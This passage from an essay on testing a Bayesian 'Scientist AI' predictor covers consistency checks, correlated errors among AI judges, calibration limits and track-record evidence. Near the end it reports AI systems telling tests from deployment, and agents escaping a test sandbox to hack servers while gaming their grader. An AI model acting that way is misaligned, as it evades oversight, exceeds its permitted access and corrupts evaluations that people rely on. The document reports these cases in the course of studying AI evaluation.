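In 2023 Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr proposed checks of this kind for AI systems whose answers people can't verify. They found that GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 failed even simple ones. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, extended the idea to ten rules of probability and measured each violation by the profit it guarantees to a gambler. If the system gives p to a statement and q to its negation, the profit in a standard type of prediction market is

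V = −2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

Forecasts of 60% and 50% total 110%, and V is about 0.01, the threshold chosen for failure. Forecasts of 89% and 1% total 90%, which is also ten points from 100%, but V is about 0.057. The measure is stricter near 0% and 100% because a few points change the odds more there.

The questions came from prediction markets and news articles, and most of the models answered 5,000 sets of related questions. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models of the time, failed the negation check on 58% of the market questions and 52% of the news questions. It did about as badly when the second question only reworded the first.

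Consistency was a useful but uneven guide to accuracy. The best check tested whether the probability a model gave to two events both happening equaled the probability of one times the probability of the other given the first. A model that gives a drug a 40% chance of approval, and a 50% chance of causing liver failure if approved, should give 20% to both happening. Violations of this rule correlated with forecasting error at 0.92 on the market questions and 0.71 on the news questions. For the negation check, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36, so on the news questions the models that contradicted themselves more were, if anything, slightly better forecasters. Paleka and colleagues point out that they tested few models, and that stronger models tend to be better at both consistency and forecasting.

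They then adjusted one model's forecasts to remove the contradictions. This made the forecasts more consistent on the rules used for the adjustment, but did not reliably improve their accuracy or their consistency on the other rules. A forecaster that answers 50% to everything would pass several of the checks perfectly. Consistent answers can therefore all be wrong, as they would be for the gene variant that no hypothesis covers.

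In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) work out how much such checks can detect. They gave models pairs of opposite statements, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. A model that accepts both has certainly made a mistake, but one that accepts only the false statement hasn't contradicted itself. In their illustration, two models both accept the false statement in 10 pairs out of 100, and in 6 of those pairs they both accept the true one as well. Without an answer key, an auditor can be sure of the 6 mistakes but can't find the other 4.

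Consistency checks miss a larger share of a model's errors if developers train it to be consistent, because it then rarely contradicts itself even when it is wrong. This applies to Scientist AI, whose training works by removing inconsistencies. Bengio and colleagues expect this training to discourage deception, since an explanation that doesn't support its conclusion should violate the rules of probability, and training would penalise it. They may well be right, but an outside auditor who applied the same rules afterwards would learn less from the model passing. The auditor would do better to keep some kinds of check out of training.

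### A second instance as judge

Another way to test an answer is to ask a second AI system about it. In the 2025 plan for Scientist AI, a second instance assesses whether releasing the first one's answer would cause harm. The second instance doesn't check whether the answer is true and can't change it. Bengio and colleagues add that another instance of the same framework could guard Scientist AI itself when the stakes are high.

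The second judge helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose each judge misses 5% of dangerous answers, so the first lets through 500 out of 10,000. If the second judge's mistakes are independent of the first's, it misses 5% of those 500, and 25 answers, or 0.25% of the total, get past both. If the second judge is an identical copy and receives the same question, it misses the same 500 answers, and 5% of the total still get past both.

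Most pairs of judges fall somewhere in between. For two judges with miss rates p₁ and p₂, Gorbett and colleagues give the proportion that both miss as

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 for independent judges and 1 for copies. With miss rates of 5% and a correlation of 0.39, both judges miss about 2.1%, or 210 dangerous answers in 10,000. The second judge still catches more than half of what the first one lets through, but eight times as many get past both as the independent figure would suggest.

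Asking the stateless Predictor the same question twice doesn't test it, but ordinary language models' answers vary by chance, so repeating a question to them is slightly more informative. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) asked two open models for up to seven verdicts on the same proof and found that the more verdicts a model gave, the less often they all agreed. Disagreement is at least a sign that the model is unsure. Agreement is weaker evidence, because a model can repeat the same mistake.

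The 2025 plan avoids exact repetition by giving the second instance a different question, but some errors can affect both answers. An instance that wrongly rates a drug as harmless will also underestimate the harm of telling doctors it is harmless. The formal safety argument in the 2026 paper doesn't address this problem, because it covers a single Predictor and the paper leaves several interacting ones to future work.

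### How often AI judges make the same mistakes

Recent measurements suggest that different language models' errors are far from independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models on multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on one leaderboard and 60% on the other. If they had picked among the wrong answers at random, they would have matched 13% and 33% of the time. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

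Larger panels don't solve the problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2.

With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would count for only about 2.6 independent votes. The majority verdict was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. A majority of nine independent judges with the same error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time.

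Kohli counted a verdict as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 human annotators, and the test deliberately included items that people disagree on. Some of the shared errors may therefore be defensible readings. But this can hardly explain the whole result, because the panel was also worth about two votes on other tasks, including one where its accuracy reached 93%.

A common remedy is to pick a judge from another company or model family. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 open models by reading the models' verdicts from their internal activity. With one reading method, choosing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Choosing a more accurate judge helped more than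 choosing one from a different family.

Shared errors also explain some of the favouritism found in AI judges. A judge that makes an error will mark the same error as correct in another model's answer. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company, and underrated stronger ones. This pattern can arise without any preference for related models, but the effect on the scores is the same.

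Models do not always judge their own work more leniently than that of others. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) compared models' verdicts on logical proofs with those of a proof checker. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 91% of its own proofs correctly and 89% of those by OpenAI's o3, while o3 judged 81% of its own proofs correctly and 92% of Gemini's. These figures don't separate bias from difficulty, since one model's proofs may be harder to judge. Comparing how often a judge accepts its own faulty proofs with how often it accepts other models' faulty proofs would measure favouritism better.

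Nobody has measured any of this for Scientist AI, but its design suggests which errors two instances would share. Two Predictors trained separately on the same prior and dataset would approximate the same ideal posterior. Their approximation errors might well differ, so the second could connect the two records that the first did not, and return 20% instead of 3%. But if no hypothesis covers the gene variant, both will return about 3%. To catch that mistake, the second Predictor would need a wider range of hypotheses, and probably data on patients who carry the variant.

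## Whether a Bayesian predictor can doubt its own model

When a Predictor estimates a 3% risk that a drug causes liver failure, the figure can mislead in two ways. The network may have approximated the ideal posterior badly, so that the ideal figure is 20%. Or the approximation may be good but every hypothesis behind it false. A Bayesian system can express doubt about its calculations much better than it can express the possibility that all its hypotheses are false.

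### Doubt about the calculation

With enough computation, one could determine whether the ideal posterior probability of liver failure is below 5%. Bengio and colleagues therefore treat the claim that it is below 5% as something the Predictor could in principle deduce, like a theorem, even if nobody wrote it down in the training data. The only exception they make is when the ideal posterior is exactly 5%.

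A network could learn to express doubt about its own calculations. Developers could give it thousands of small problems whose exact posteriors they can compute, and ask whether each posterior is below a threshold. When the network can't work out the answer, it scores best by giving the proportion of similar problems in which the posterior is below the threshold. It might learn, for instance, that its quick answers are often ten points off when a trial has many records.

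But "similar" here means similar as far as the network can detect, and the same limited network answers both questions. If it failed to connect the two records that would have justified 20%, it may also be unable to distinguish this drug from the many for which 3% was about right. This kind of training can teach a network how often it is wrong on questions that look hard, but it helps less with hard questions that look easy.

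The other option is to use the Predictor's ordinary answer with a margin for approximation error. Bengio and colleagues allow the bound on that error to fail for a small share of queries.

Because the bound allows exceptions, it can hold even when many of the reassuring answers are badly wrong. Suppose the error is at most one percentage point on 99% of 10,000 queries, and larger on the other 100. If 200 answers are below 4%, all 100 bad answers could be among them, which would make half of the reassuring answers wrong. A user who receives a low figure needs to know the error rate among low figures, and the overall bound doesn't provide it.

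The guarantee is also asymptotic, and Bengio and colleagues don't say how fast the error shrinks during training. A developer therefore can't use the theory to calculate how wide a margin a particular system needs. The paper recommends wide margins, and withholding answers when the approximation error is large, but a developer would need another way to estimate that error to do either.

### A forecaster that is certain of its own calibration

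If the hypotheses are wrong, more computation only brings the system closer to a misleading number. Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, proved a theorem that shows how hard it is for a Bayesian forecaster to express doubt about its own hypotheses.

Dawid's forecaster gives a probability of rain for the next day, and learns each outcome before making the next forecast. The forecaster is coherent, so all the forecasts come from a single probability distribution, Π, over everything that might happen. Somebody then chooses a set of days on which to check the forecasts. They can use any rule they like, as long as they decide whether to include each day before they see its weather. Among the chosen days up to day k, let p_k be the proportion on which it rained and π_k the average forecast. If the number of chosen days grows without limit, then

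p_k − π_k → 0, with Π-probability 1.

The forecaster is therefore certain that the forecasts will match the frequencies in the long run. The proof relies on a coherent forecast being the expected value of the outcome, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0. Under the forecaster's own probabilities, each day's error averages zero whatever happened before, so the errors cancel out over time. If the checkers could choose days after seeing the weather, they could choose only dry ones and the theorem would fail.

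No evidence can reduce this certainty. Suppose that each day the forecaster names a temperature and gives the next day's maximum a 50% chance of exceeding it. If the maximum exceeds the named temperature on 80 of the first 100 days, something has gone badly wrong, since the forecaster gave less than a one-in-a-billion chance to 80 or more such days. Yet the forecaster still gives a 50% chance that the next maximum will exceed the named temperature. Correcting that 50% in light of the record would be incoherent, because the forecaster already took the record into account when naming the temperature.

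The problem is easiest to see in a system that considers too few hypotheses. For example, a system might assume that a coin's flips are independent and that each has the same unknown chance of giving a 1. It starts by treating every chance from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After r ones in n flips, it assigns a probability of (r + 1)/(n + 2) to a 1 on the next flip.

The flips then come out 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. After 1,000 flips, the system's forecast for the next flip is 501/1,002, or 50%. It gives a probability of about (1/2)^20, roughly one in a million, that the next 20 flips will keep alternating. They do, and its forecast is now 511/1,022, still 50%. It again gives a probability of about one in a million that the 20 flips after that will alternate.

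The system can't learn from the order of the flips because each of its hypotheses treats all orderings of ten 0s and ten 1s as equally likely. Its estimate of the coin's chance of producing a 1 still becomes slightly more precise with every flip.

Dawid used this model to show that ordinary calibration can be a weak test. The system gives forecasts of about 50%, and a 1 comes up half the time, so it passes. A better test checks only the flips that follow a 1. The forecasts for those flips are also about 50%, but none of them gives a 1. If asked beforehand, the system would have given a probability of more than 99.9% that 1s would make up between 40% and 60% of such flips over the next 1,000 flips. *Calibeating*, a paper on how to improve on other people's forecasts, gives a similar example in which it rains every other day. Always forecasting 50% is calibrated, and so is forecasting 100%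 on rainy days and 0% on dry days, but the average squared error is 0.25 for the first method and 0 for the second.

The Predictor is stateless and has a fixed dataset, so unlike Dawid's forecaster, it may answer thousands of questions without learning any of the outcomes. This gives it more room to doubt its own calibration. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, found that coherent forecasters always expect to be calibrated if they learn each outcome as they go. Without that feedback, they expect to be calibrated only if a further condition holds.

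For example, suppose 1,000 drugs have all passed the same laboratory test (the figures are invented). There is a 90% chance that the test is sound, in which case 1% of the drugs are toxic, and a 10% chance that it is flawed, in which case 21% are. The Predictor gives each drug

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 21% = 3%.

The Predictor can also work out that the proportion of toxic drugs will be close to either 1% or 21%, and almost certainly not the 3% probability it gives each drug. It can therefore predict that its answers will be miscalibrated as a group, and a user who asks about this will learn that the answers all depend on one test. But the Predictor can express this doubt only because one of its hypotheses is that the test is flawed. If it had considered only sound tests, it would have given each drug a 1% probability and expected about 1% of the drugs to be toxic.

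### Whether the right hypothesis is on the list

The system with the coin would have recovered quickly if its hypotheses had included alternation. Suppose it had given a prior probability of one in a million to the hypothesis that the flips go 0, 1, 0, 1 forever. The independent-flip hypotheses together give the first 20 outcomes a probability of about one in 3.9 million, while the alternation hypothesis gives them a probability of 100%. The probability of alternation is therefore about 80% after 20 flips and above 99.9% after 30.

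This is why the 2026 safety paper requires the ideal posterior to cover at least one correct causal model. Bengio and colleagues support this requirement by noting that their models can be programs of any length, so every known scientific theory should be expressible as one. Every model also has a prior above zero. Alternation takes a very short program, so it would start with a relatively high prior.

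However, no list of hypotheses can cover everything. Dawid had wondered whether a coherent forecaster could be calibrated whatever the weather did. *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (Oakes, 1985) showed that none could, by describing weather that would make any given forecaster miscalibrated. If the forecast is 50% or less, the true chance of rain is 50 points higher. If the forecast is above 50%, the true chance is 100% minus the forecast. It therefore rains on 80% of days with a 30% forecast and on 30% of days with a 70% forecast.

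A coherent forecaster must give zero prior probability to weather that always does the opposite of its forecasts. Otherwise it would give some probability to being miscalibrated, which Dawid's theorem rules out. Every coherent forecaster therefore leaves out at least one possible world, so the requirement that its hypotheses include a correct model is always a substantive assumption. Real weather is unlikely to behave this way, but an opponent with a copy of a forecasting system could run it on each case and try to arrange the opposite of what it predicts.

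Errors in the dataset can also exclude the truth, because the ideal posterior assigns 100% probability to every record stored as a fact. If a manufacturer claims that no patient suffered liver damage, and the pipeline wrongly stores that claim as a direct measurement, the ideal posterior assigns 0% probability to the record being false. If a user asked whether the record was false, a well-trained Predictor would then answer close to 0%, however much other evidence pointed to a mistake. Bengio and colleagues accept that such errors may occasionally happen, and recommend checks on the data and more cautious answers.

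Including the correct hypothesis may not help much if the data don't bear on it. A family of models this broad should include one in which a rare gene variant makes the drug dangerous. But if the trial enrolled no carriers, its results can't favour that model over one in which the variant is harmless, so the predictor's answer depends heavily on the prior and on evidence from other drugs. The network might also fail to take the dangerous-variant model into account, which would leave patients no safer than if the family had omitted it. The error would then be one of approximation rather than misspecification.

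### The charge of immodesty

Some philosophers think that a Bayesian's certainty of eventual success counts against Bayesianism as a theory of rational belief. *Bayesian Orgulity* (Belot 2013) considers an observer who sees an endless sequence of 0s and 1s one digit at a time. The observer tries to judge whether the whole sequence has a property that no finite stretch can settle, such as repeating one block of digits forever.

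Belot calls a Bayesian open-minded about whether a sequence of digits is periodic if, whatever digits they have seen, some further digits would raise their probability that it is periodic to at least 50% and others would lower it below 50%. An opponent who chooses the digits can exploit this by repeating a pattern until the probability reaches 50%, breaking the pattern until it falls below 50%, and then starting again. The Bayesian keeps changing their mind and never settles on the truth.

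Belot uses a game to illustrate that the sequences that defeat a Bayesian, by making them change their mind endlessly, are typical in a mathematical sense. Two players take turns adding blocks of digits to a sequence, and the second tries to defeat the Bayesian. Whatever the first player does, the second can always add a block that makes the Bayesian change their mind again. Yet every Bayesian gives zero probability to meeting such a sequence. Belot objects that a reasonable person could prefer a method and still think it has some chance of failing.

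*Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences* (2018) replies that this standard of typicality defeats itself, because it would require extreme opinions about long-run frequencies. Nielsen and Stewart note in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity* that anyone who thinks a coin is fair is certain that the proportion of heads will approach half, yet the sequences in which this happens are untypical in Belot's sense. A ban on being certain of untypical outcomes would therefore prohibit believing that a coin is fair. But Nielsen and Stewart think Belot needs only the weaker claim that modesty is sometimes permissible.

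Elga (2015), in *Bayesian humility*, makes modesty permissible by giving up countable additivity. This rule says that if the possibilities in an infinite list (numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on) exclude one another, the probability that one of them is true is the sum of their separate probabilities. Nielsen and Stewart compare Elga's move to an old argument about a lottery with one ticket for every whole number. Under the rule, the tickets' chances of winning must add up to 1. Equal chances can't do this, because they add up to infinity if each is positive and to zero if each is zero, so anyone who regards the lottery as fair has to give up the rule.

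In *Edenic Orgulity*, Belot (2023) accepts that changes of this kind can answer the original argument. But Belot also thinks that at least some rational priors should be computable, and sees obstacles to computing priors that break the rule. Those obstacles would be a serious drawback for a Predictor, which has to run on a computer.

Belot also gives a new version of the argument, based on a bet. A coin has an unknown bias, and after each flip the player must guess whether the bias is a rational number (a fraction of whole numbers). The player wins a small prize if the guesses eventually settle on the truth, and suffers something very bad if they don't. No strategy wins for every possible bias, so refusing to play seems reasonable. But a standard Bayesian is certain of winning and so accepts the bet.

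According to *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds* (2015), these worries largely disappear if we consider only a finite number of observations, however large. That seems right for questions about endless sequences, since nobody will wait forever for an answer. But the system with the coin gave odds of a million to one against something that happened within 20 flips, so misplaced confidence can matter in the short run too. Letting the system give 5% to "all my hypotheses are wrong" wouldn't solve that problem, because it would still need some way to decide what to predict in that case.

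### Why a system can't expect to be mostly wrong

Egan and Elga (2005), in *I Can't Believe I'm Stupid*, distinguish believing that one's judgements are merely unreliable from the stronger self-doubt of believing that they are usually the opposite of the truth. A weather forecaster whose predictions have no connection with the weather is useless, but one who is nearly always wrong is useful to other people, who can expect the reverse of each prediction. The forecaster can't do the same without giving up the original opinions. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* notes, people who doubt their own judgement have to use that judgement to do so.

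Egan and Elga prove limits on how far people can reasonably think themselves mistaken about a subject. A simple calculation shows why. A system that gives 90% to each of ten statements expects one of them to be false. It can't give more than a one-in-six chance to six or more being false, because that alone would raise the expected number above one. This limit holds however closely the statements are related. If the system learned that most statements it rates at 90% are false, it would have to lower those ratings, and what it learned would no longer apply to its current opinions.

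Bommarito (2010), in *Rationally self-ascribed anti-expertise*, argues that real people are sometimes more rational if they consider themselves anti-experts. The Predictor is in some ways more like a real person than an ideal reasoner, because it only approximates coherent probabilities and doesn't remember its answers. It might assign 90% probability to a drug being safe and then, when given a description of its own design, assign 80% to the claim that such a network's verdict on this drug is wrong. The two answers are inconsistent, but that would at least alert the user to a fault.

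### Learning doubt from outcomes

Another way to measure how wrong a system is likely to be is to look at its past errors. *DEUP* (2021) trains a second model to predict the errors that the first one makes on data outside its training set. Some of that error is unavoidable, since nobody can reliably predict a fair coin. The method therefore subtracts an estimate of the noise:

u(x) = e(x) − a(x),

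where x is the input, e(x) is the predicted error and a(x) is the part due to noise. The remainder, u(x), is the error that better knowledge could remove.

For the alternating coin, a forecast of 50% has a squared error of 0.25 on every flip, so e(x) is 0.25. If the engineers believe that the flips are random, they will set a(x) to 0.25, and the estimated ignorance will be zero. If they know that the flips alternate, they will set a(x) to zero, and the estimated ignorance will be 0.25. The estimate of ignorance is therefore only as accurate as the estimate of the noise. Engineers without a noise estimate can assume that the noise is the same for all inputs, but this only lets them rank the inputs by uncertainty.

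*Experts Don't Cheat* (2024) avoids this problem by training a model on pairs of independent outcomes for the same input. The model predicts the first outcome, then predicts the second after seeing the first. The paper compares this to a student who peeks at someone else's answer, which helps only if the student doesn't already know it.

Imagine a box of coins with different biases, each of which someone flips twice. The model gives 50% to a 1 on the first flip. After seeing a 1, it gives 90% to another 1 on the second flip. The improvement shows that it was missing information about the coin. Let p be a coin's true chance of giving a 1. If the model's predictions for pairs are calibrated, the average of p is 0.50 and the average of p² is 0.50 × 0.90 = 0.45. The average squared gap between the model's 50% and the true chance is therefore

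0.45 − 0.50² = 0.20.

The total squared error on a single flip is 0.25, so 0.20 of it comes from ignorance and 0.05 from noise. This would happen if about half the coins gave a 1 roughly 95% of the time and the other half roughly 5%. If the coins had all been fair, seeing the first flip would not have helped, and the gap would have been zero.

This method doesn't need the correct hypothesis to be on a list. If the model is miscalibrated, a separate set of paired outcomes can correct for that without any assumptions about the form of the process. But the method needs two outcomes for the same input, and a dam goes through each winter only once. It also adds nothing when the question has a fixed answer. If the model gives a 3% probability that a drug causes liver failure, seeing one "yes" would raise its probability of a second "yes" to 100%. The formula then gives 0.03 − 0.03² ≈ 0.029, which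 can be calculated from the 3% alone. Pairs are more useful for a question such as what proportion of patients a drug harms.

With more than two outcomes per input, the model can learn more about the individual risks behind an average. Suppose a company has two groups of drugs, and each group harms 10% of patients on average. In the first group, half the drugs harm nobody and half harm 20% of patients. In the second, four-fifths of the drugs harm 5% of patients and one-fifth harm 30%. If someone gives a random drug from either group to two patients, it harms both 2% of the time, so pairs of outcomes can't distinguish the groups. With three patients, it harms all of them 0.40% of the time in the first group and 0.55% in the second.

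*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) extends the method to any number of outcomes, k. If the model's predictions about groups of k outcomes are within a distance ε of the truth, its estimate of the average of p^i is off by at most iε/2, for any power i up to k. This bound guarantees that the two groups of drugs can be told apart only if ε is below about 0.0005, which would probably take a lot of data to achieve.

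### Caution among the plausible hypotheses

A system can also be cautious by giving more weight to hypotheses that predict harm. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) imagine a committee of wise people with different theories, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. If the committee assumes the highest risk that any member predicts, it can't underestimate the true risk. Since some theories fit the data better than others, the researchers also consider how plausible each one is.

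For each theory τ, the method multiplies its posterior probability given the data D by the risk of harm it predicts for an action in context x. Call the theory with the largest product τ̃, and the true theory τ*. With enough data,

P(H | x, τ*, D) ≤ P(H | x, τ̃, D),

so the risk according to τ̃ is at least as high as the true risk. The table gives an invented example.

| Theory | Posterior probability | Predicted risk of harm | Product |
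|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 1% | 0.009 |
| B | 9% | 20% | 0.018 |
| C | 1% | 30% | 0.003 |

The ordinary Bayesian estimate is the sum of the products, which is 3%. The cautious estimate is 20%, because theory B has the largest product. A guardrail with a 5% limit would allow the action using the ordinary estimate and block it using the cautious one.

If theory C is true, however, the real risk is 30%, and even the cautious estimate is too low. The theorem allows this when there is too little data, and in general it doesn't give the amount needed. It also assumes that the observations are independent samples from one source. For other kinds of data, the paper's bounds hold only with a certain probability, and raising that probability generally makes them looser.

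All of these bounds require the true theory to have a prior above zero. Suppose a harmful event will occur if the alternating coin's next flip is a 1. After 1,000 flips, the last of which was a 0, the true risk is 100%. But every plausible theory of independent flips puts the risk at around 50%, so the cautious estimate is also about 50%.

Dawid's answer was that because a forecasting system can't express doubt about itself, the people using it should treat it as provisional, and change or discard it if its predictions clearly conflict with what happens. For the coin, they would decide in advance to check how often a 1 follows a 1, and reject the system when they found that it never does. In a comment published with Dawid's paper, the statistician Joseph Kadane objected that no finite run of outcomes can prove that a forecaster is miscalibrated in the long run. He added that a complete probability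 distribution would already specify how to respond to every possible result, but that people can't write one down. Engineers can't foresee everything either, so they have good reason to keep the option of replacing the system. Dawid admitted, though, that the replacement isn't guaranteed to be better calibrated.

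## What evidence about itself a predictor may use, and how much it tells

Anyone deciding whether to keep or replace a Predictor needs evidence about it, and so does the Predictor if it is to do more than guess when answering self-questions. Two tests help to sort good evidence from bad. Evidence fails the influence test if the system's own answers could have shaped it, as when an applicant writes their own job reference. It fails the contrast test if an unreliable system would have produced the same evidence, as with a reference from an employer who praises everyone. In that case the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

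### The system's own earlier statements

A Predictor's past answers are the easiest evidence to misuse. Suppose an early version estimates that a drug has a 3% chance of causing liver failure, and the estimate ends up in a later version's dataset. If the pipeline stored the estimate as a fact about the drug, the later version would inherit any mistake and have no way to correct it.

The pipeline should treat an earlier Predictor like any other source, and record only that this version gave the drug 3% on a certain date. Because the pipeline also stores program outputs as facts, and a Predictor's answer is a program output, the 3% could be mistaken for a fact about the drug. The output shows only that the program returned 3%, not that the ideal posterior is 3%, let alone that the drug is safe.

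Repetition can make one answer look like several independent ones. Suppose a source is three times as likely to call a harmless drug safe as a toxic one, and 10% of such drugs are toxic (the figures are invented). One statement that a drug is safe lowers the probability that it is toxic to about 3.6%, and five independent statements lower it to about 0.05%. But if one statement came from the Predictor and the other four from journalists repeating it, the probability should still be about 3.6%. A causal model can represent the copying, but the dataset may not show where the journalists got their information, in which case their statements would look like independent support for the Predictor's own answer.

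### The timing rule

Bengio and colleagues block a more direct loop by requiring each Predictor to learn only from records that were complete before its first answer. The results of its forecasts can be used only in a later training run.

Suppose a first version learns from records up to the end of 2027 and answers questions during 2028. A second version, trained in 2029, can learn from the first version's forecasts and their outcomes. If a user asks the second version how reliable it is, the only Scientist AI track record in its dataset is its predecessor's. The first version had no predecessor, so it could reason only from the records of other human and AI forecasters.

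The rule restricts only training, so people can still score the first version's forecasts during 2028. They could then include the result in a query: "A network of this design gave 300 drugs a probability of about 3%, and nine of them proved toxic." The Predictor can take this into account for that query only. It has no records of its own to check the claim against, so the accuracy of its answer depends on the accuracy of the score the user supplied.

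A predecessor's record can still fail the influence test, because a simple score penalises warnings that people acted on and rewards self-fulfilling predictions. Scorers can avoid this by using questions whose answers don't depend on forecasts, such as whether a drug is toxic. They can also seal some forecasts until the events are over, which works like Armstrong and O'Rourke's erasures. Sealing keeps a forecast from influencing events, but it also means that nobody can act on the forecast in time.

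Developers also can't just ask the second version to "forecast" the events of 2028, because its training data includes the outcomes. They could train a trial copy on the records up to the end of 2027 and test that, but the version they release will be a different model, trained on the later records as well.

### When the record transfers to a successor

How well a predecessor's record applies to its successor depends on what caused the errors. A successor with the same prior and no new data on carriers will repeat the mistake about the gene variant, but its approximation errors may affect different answers. Users then couldn't tell from a list of the predecessor's mistakes which of the successor's answers to doubt, even if the two had similar overall error rates.

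The new questions also have to be similar to the old ones, and a good record can change what people ask. If the first version does well on routine drugs, doctors may start asking the second about unusual ones.

Then there is the chance that the update broke something, for example by changing how the pipeline separates facts from claims. Suppose the predecessor gave badly misleading answers to 1% of questions, and there is a 5% chance that the update introduced a fault that raises the rate to 20%. The successor's expected rate is

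0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 20% = 1.95%.

More than half of this comes from the possible new fault. Even if the predecessor had answered a million questions without a bad answer, the successor's expected rate of bad answers would still be about 1%. Only evidence about the update or the successor itself can reduce the risk from a new fault.

Forecasting contests show how quickly a record can go out of date. The platform Metaculus compares AI forecasting bots with professional human forecasters on questions about upcoming events. Its scores do fairly well on the influence test, since the events decide who was right and a bot can seldom do much to change them. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The professionals had led by about 20 points in the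 second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. The spring result was a good guide to the summer, but by spring the 2025 result would have been badly misleading. Here the newer systems were better than the old record suggested, but if they had become worse by a similar amount, the record would have given users false reassurance.

In mid-2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* drew a similar conclusion from a benchmark that compares AI models with people who have exceptional forecasting records.

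These scores are good evidence that AI systems can forecast ordinary events about as well as skilled people. They are weaker evidence about harder cases, because a bot that copied its forecasts from a betting market might also score well but would have nothing to copy when a doctor asked about a new drug. The result for the best ten bots is also weak evidence about a bot picked at random, since a team of all 274 bots scored about 12 points below the professionals.

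### Failures too rare to show up

Track records are least informative about rare failures. Suppose a Predictor has handled 300 cases without one. If it fails at a rate p and the cases are independent, the probability of a clean record is

(1 − p)^300.

The probability of a clean record is about 4.9% for a failure rate of 1%, 22% for a rate of 0.5%, and 74% for a rate of 0.1%. At the usual 95% confidence level, the clean record therefore rules out only failure rates above about 1%. A system that fails once in a thousand cases would probably have the same clean record as one that never fails, so the record does poorly on the contrast test.

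As a rule of thumb, n clean cases rule out failure rates above about 3/n, so ruling out rates above one in a million would take about three million clean cases. The cases must also be independent. If all 300 drugs had passed the same laboratory test, and that test might be flawed, they would provide much less evidence than 300 independent cases.

The guardrail depends on even smaller differences. In an earlier example, the Predictor put the risk of harm from releasing an answer at 0.0012 when the correct figure was 0.0015, and this error let the answer through. Even if people could observe whether each of many similar releases led to harm, a statistical test with a 5% false-alarm rate would need about 89,000 releases to have an 80% chance of detecting the error.

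Testers can learn more from a limited number of cases if they know where failures are likely. Suppose only one question in 1,000 is difficult, and the Predictor is tested on 300 difficult questions and gets all 300 right. Its failure rate on difficult questions is then probably below 1%, so they should cause a failure in fewer than one in 100,000 questions overall. This works only for the kinds of difficulty that the testers have thought of. For example, a question about a drug that harms carriers of an unknown gene variant would look easy.

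### Facts about design, and tests from outside

Facts about how engineers built and trained a system usually pass the influence test, because they are settled before the system releases anything. The contrast test is harder to pass. In the example of the 1,000 Predictors, 900 were reliable and 100 were not, but all of them could have had the same design. A third-person description of that design would support an initial estimate of 90% that a Predictor is reliable, but a user couldn't learn from it which kind they had. To find out, they need a fact that differs between good and bad systems, such as an audit's finding that the system stores manufacturers' claims as facts.

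Bengio and colleagues suggest testing the training method as a whole by training Predictors from many random starting points, grouping them by how well they met the training objective, and searching each group for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute the claim that dangerous Predictors are rare. If the search found none, that would support the claim only as far as the search could recognise dangerous Predictors, and Bengio and colleagues accept that such searches can't certify safety on their own.

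They also propose testing with pairs of questions that differ in one respect. A tester might ask how likely a drug is to be safe, and then how likely its manufacturer is to say so. The manufacturer has a motive to call the drug safe even if it isn't, so the two probabilities should often differ. If they were always nearly equal, the Predictor might have learned to imitate its sources rather than judge them. This pair of questions does well on the contrast test because it targets a particular fault, and the tester can predict how that fault would affect the answers. Translations and paraphrases of the same question serve as consistency checks.

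Outside tests lose much of their value if a system can tell them apart from ordinary use, because an unreliable system could pass by behaving well only during tests. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that its recent models can distinguish training from deployment, and similar remarks about OpenAI's models. The paper also describes an OpenAI cybersecurity test in which AI agents escaped their test environment and kept hacking into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, while working out how to satisfy the program that graded them. That test failed on influence as well as contrast, because the agents were trying to manipulate their own grade.

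A Predictor without goals has no reason to do this. But outside tests are partly meant to check whether training kept goals out, so a tester can't assume it did. The tester can at least make test queries look like ordinary ones. This is easier because the Predictor has no memory, so it can't learn from one query that the next is likely to be a test.

### Disagreement among sampled explanations

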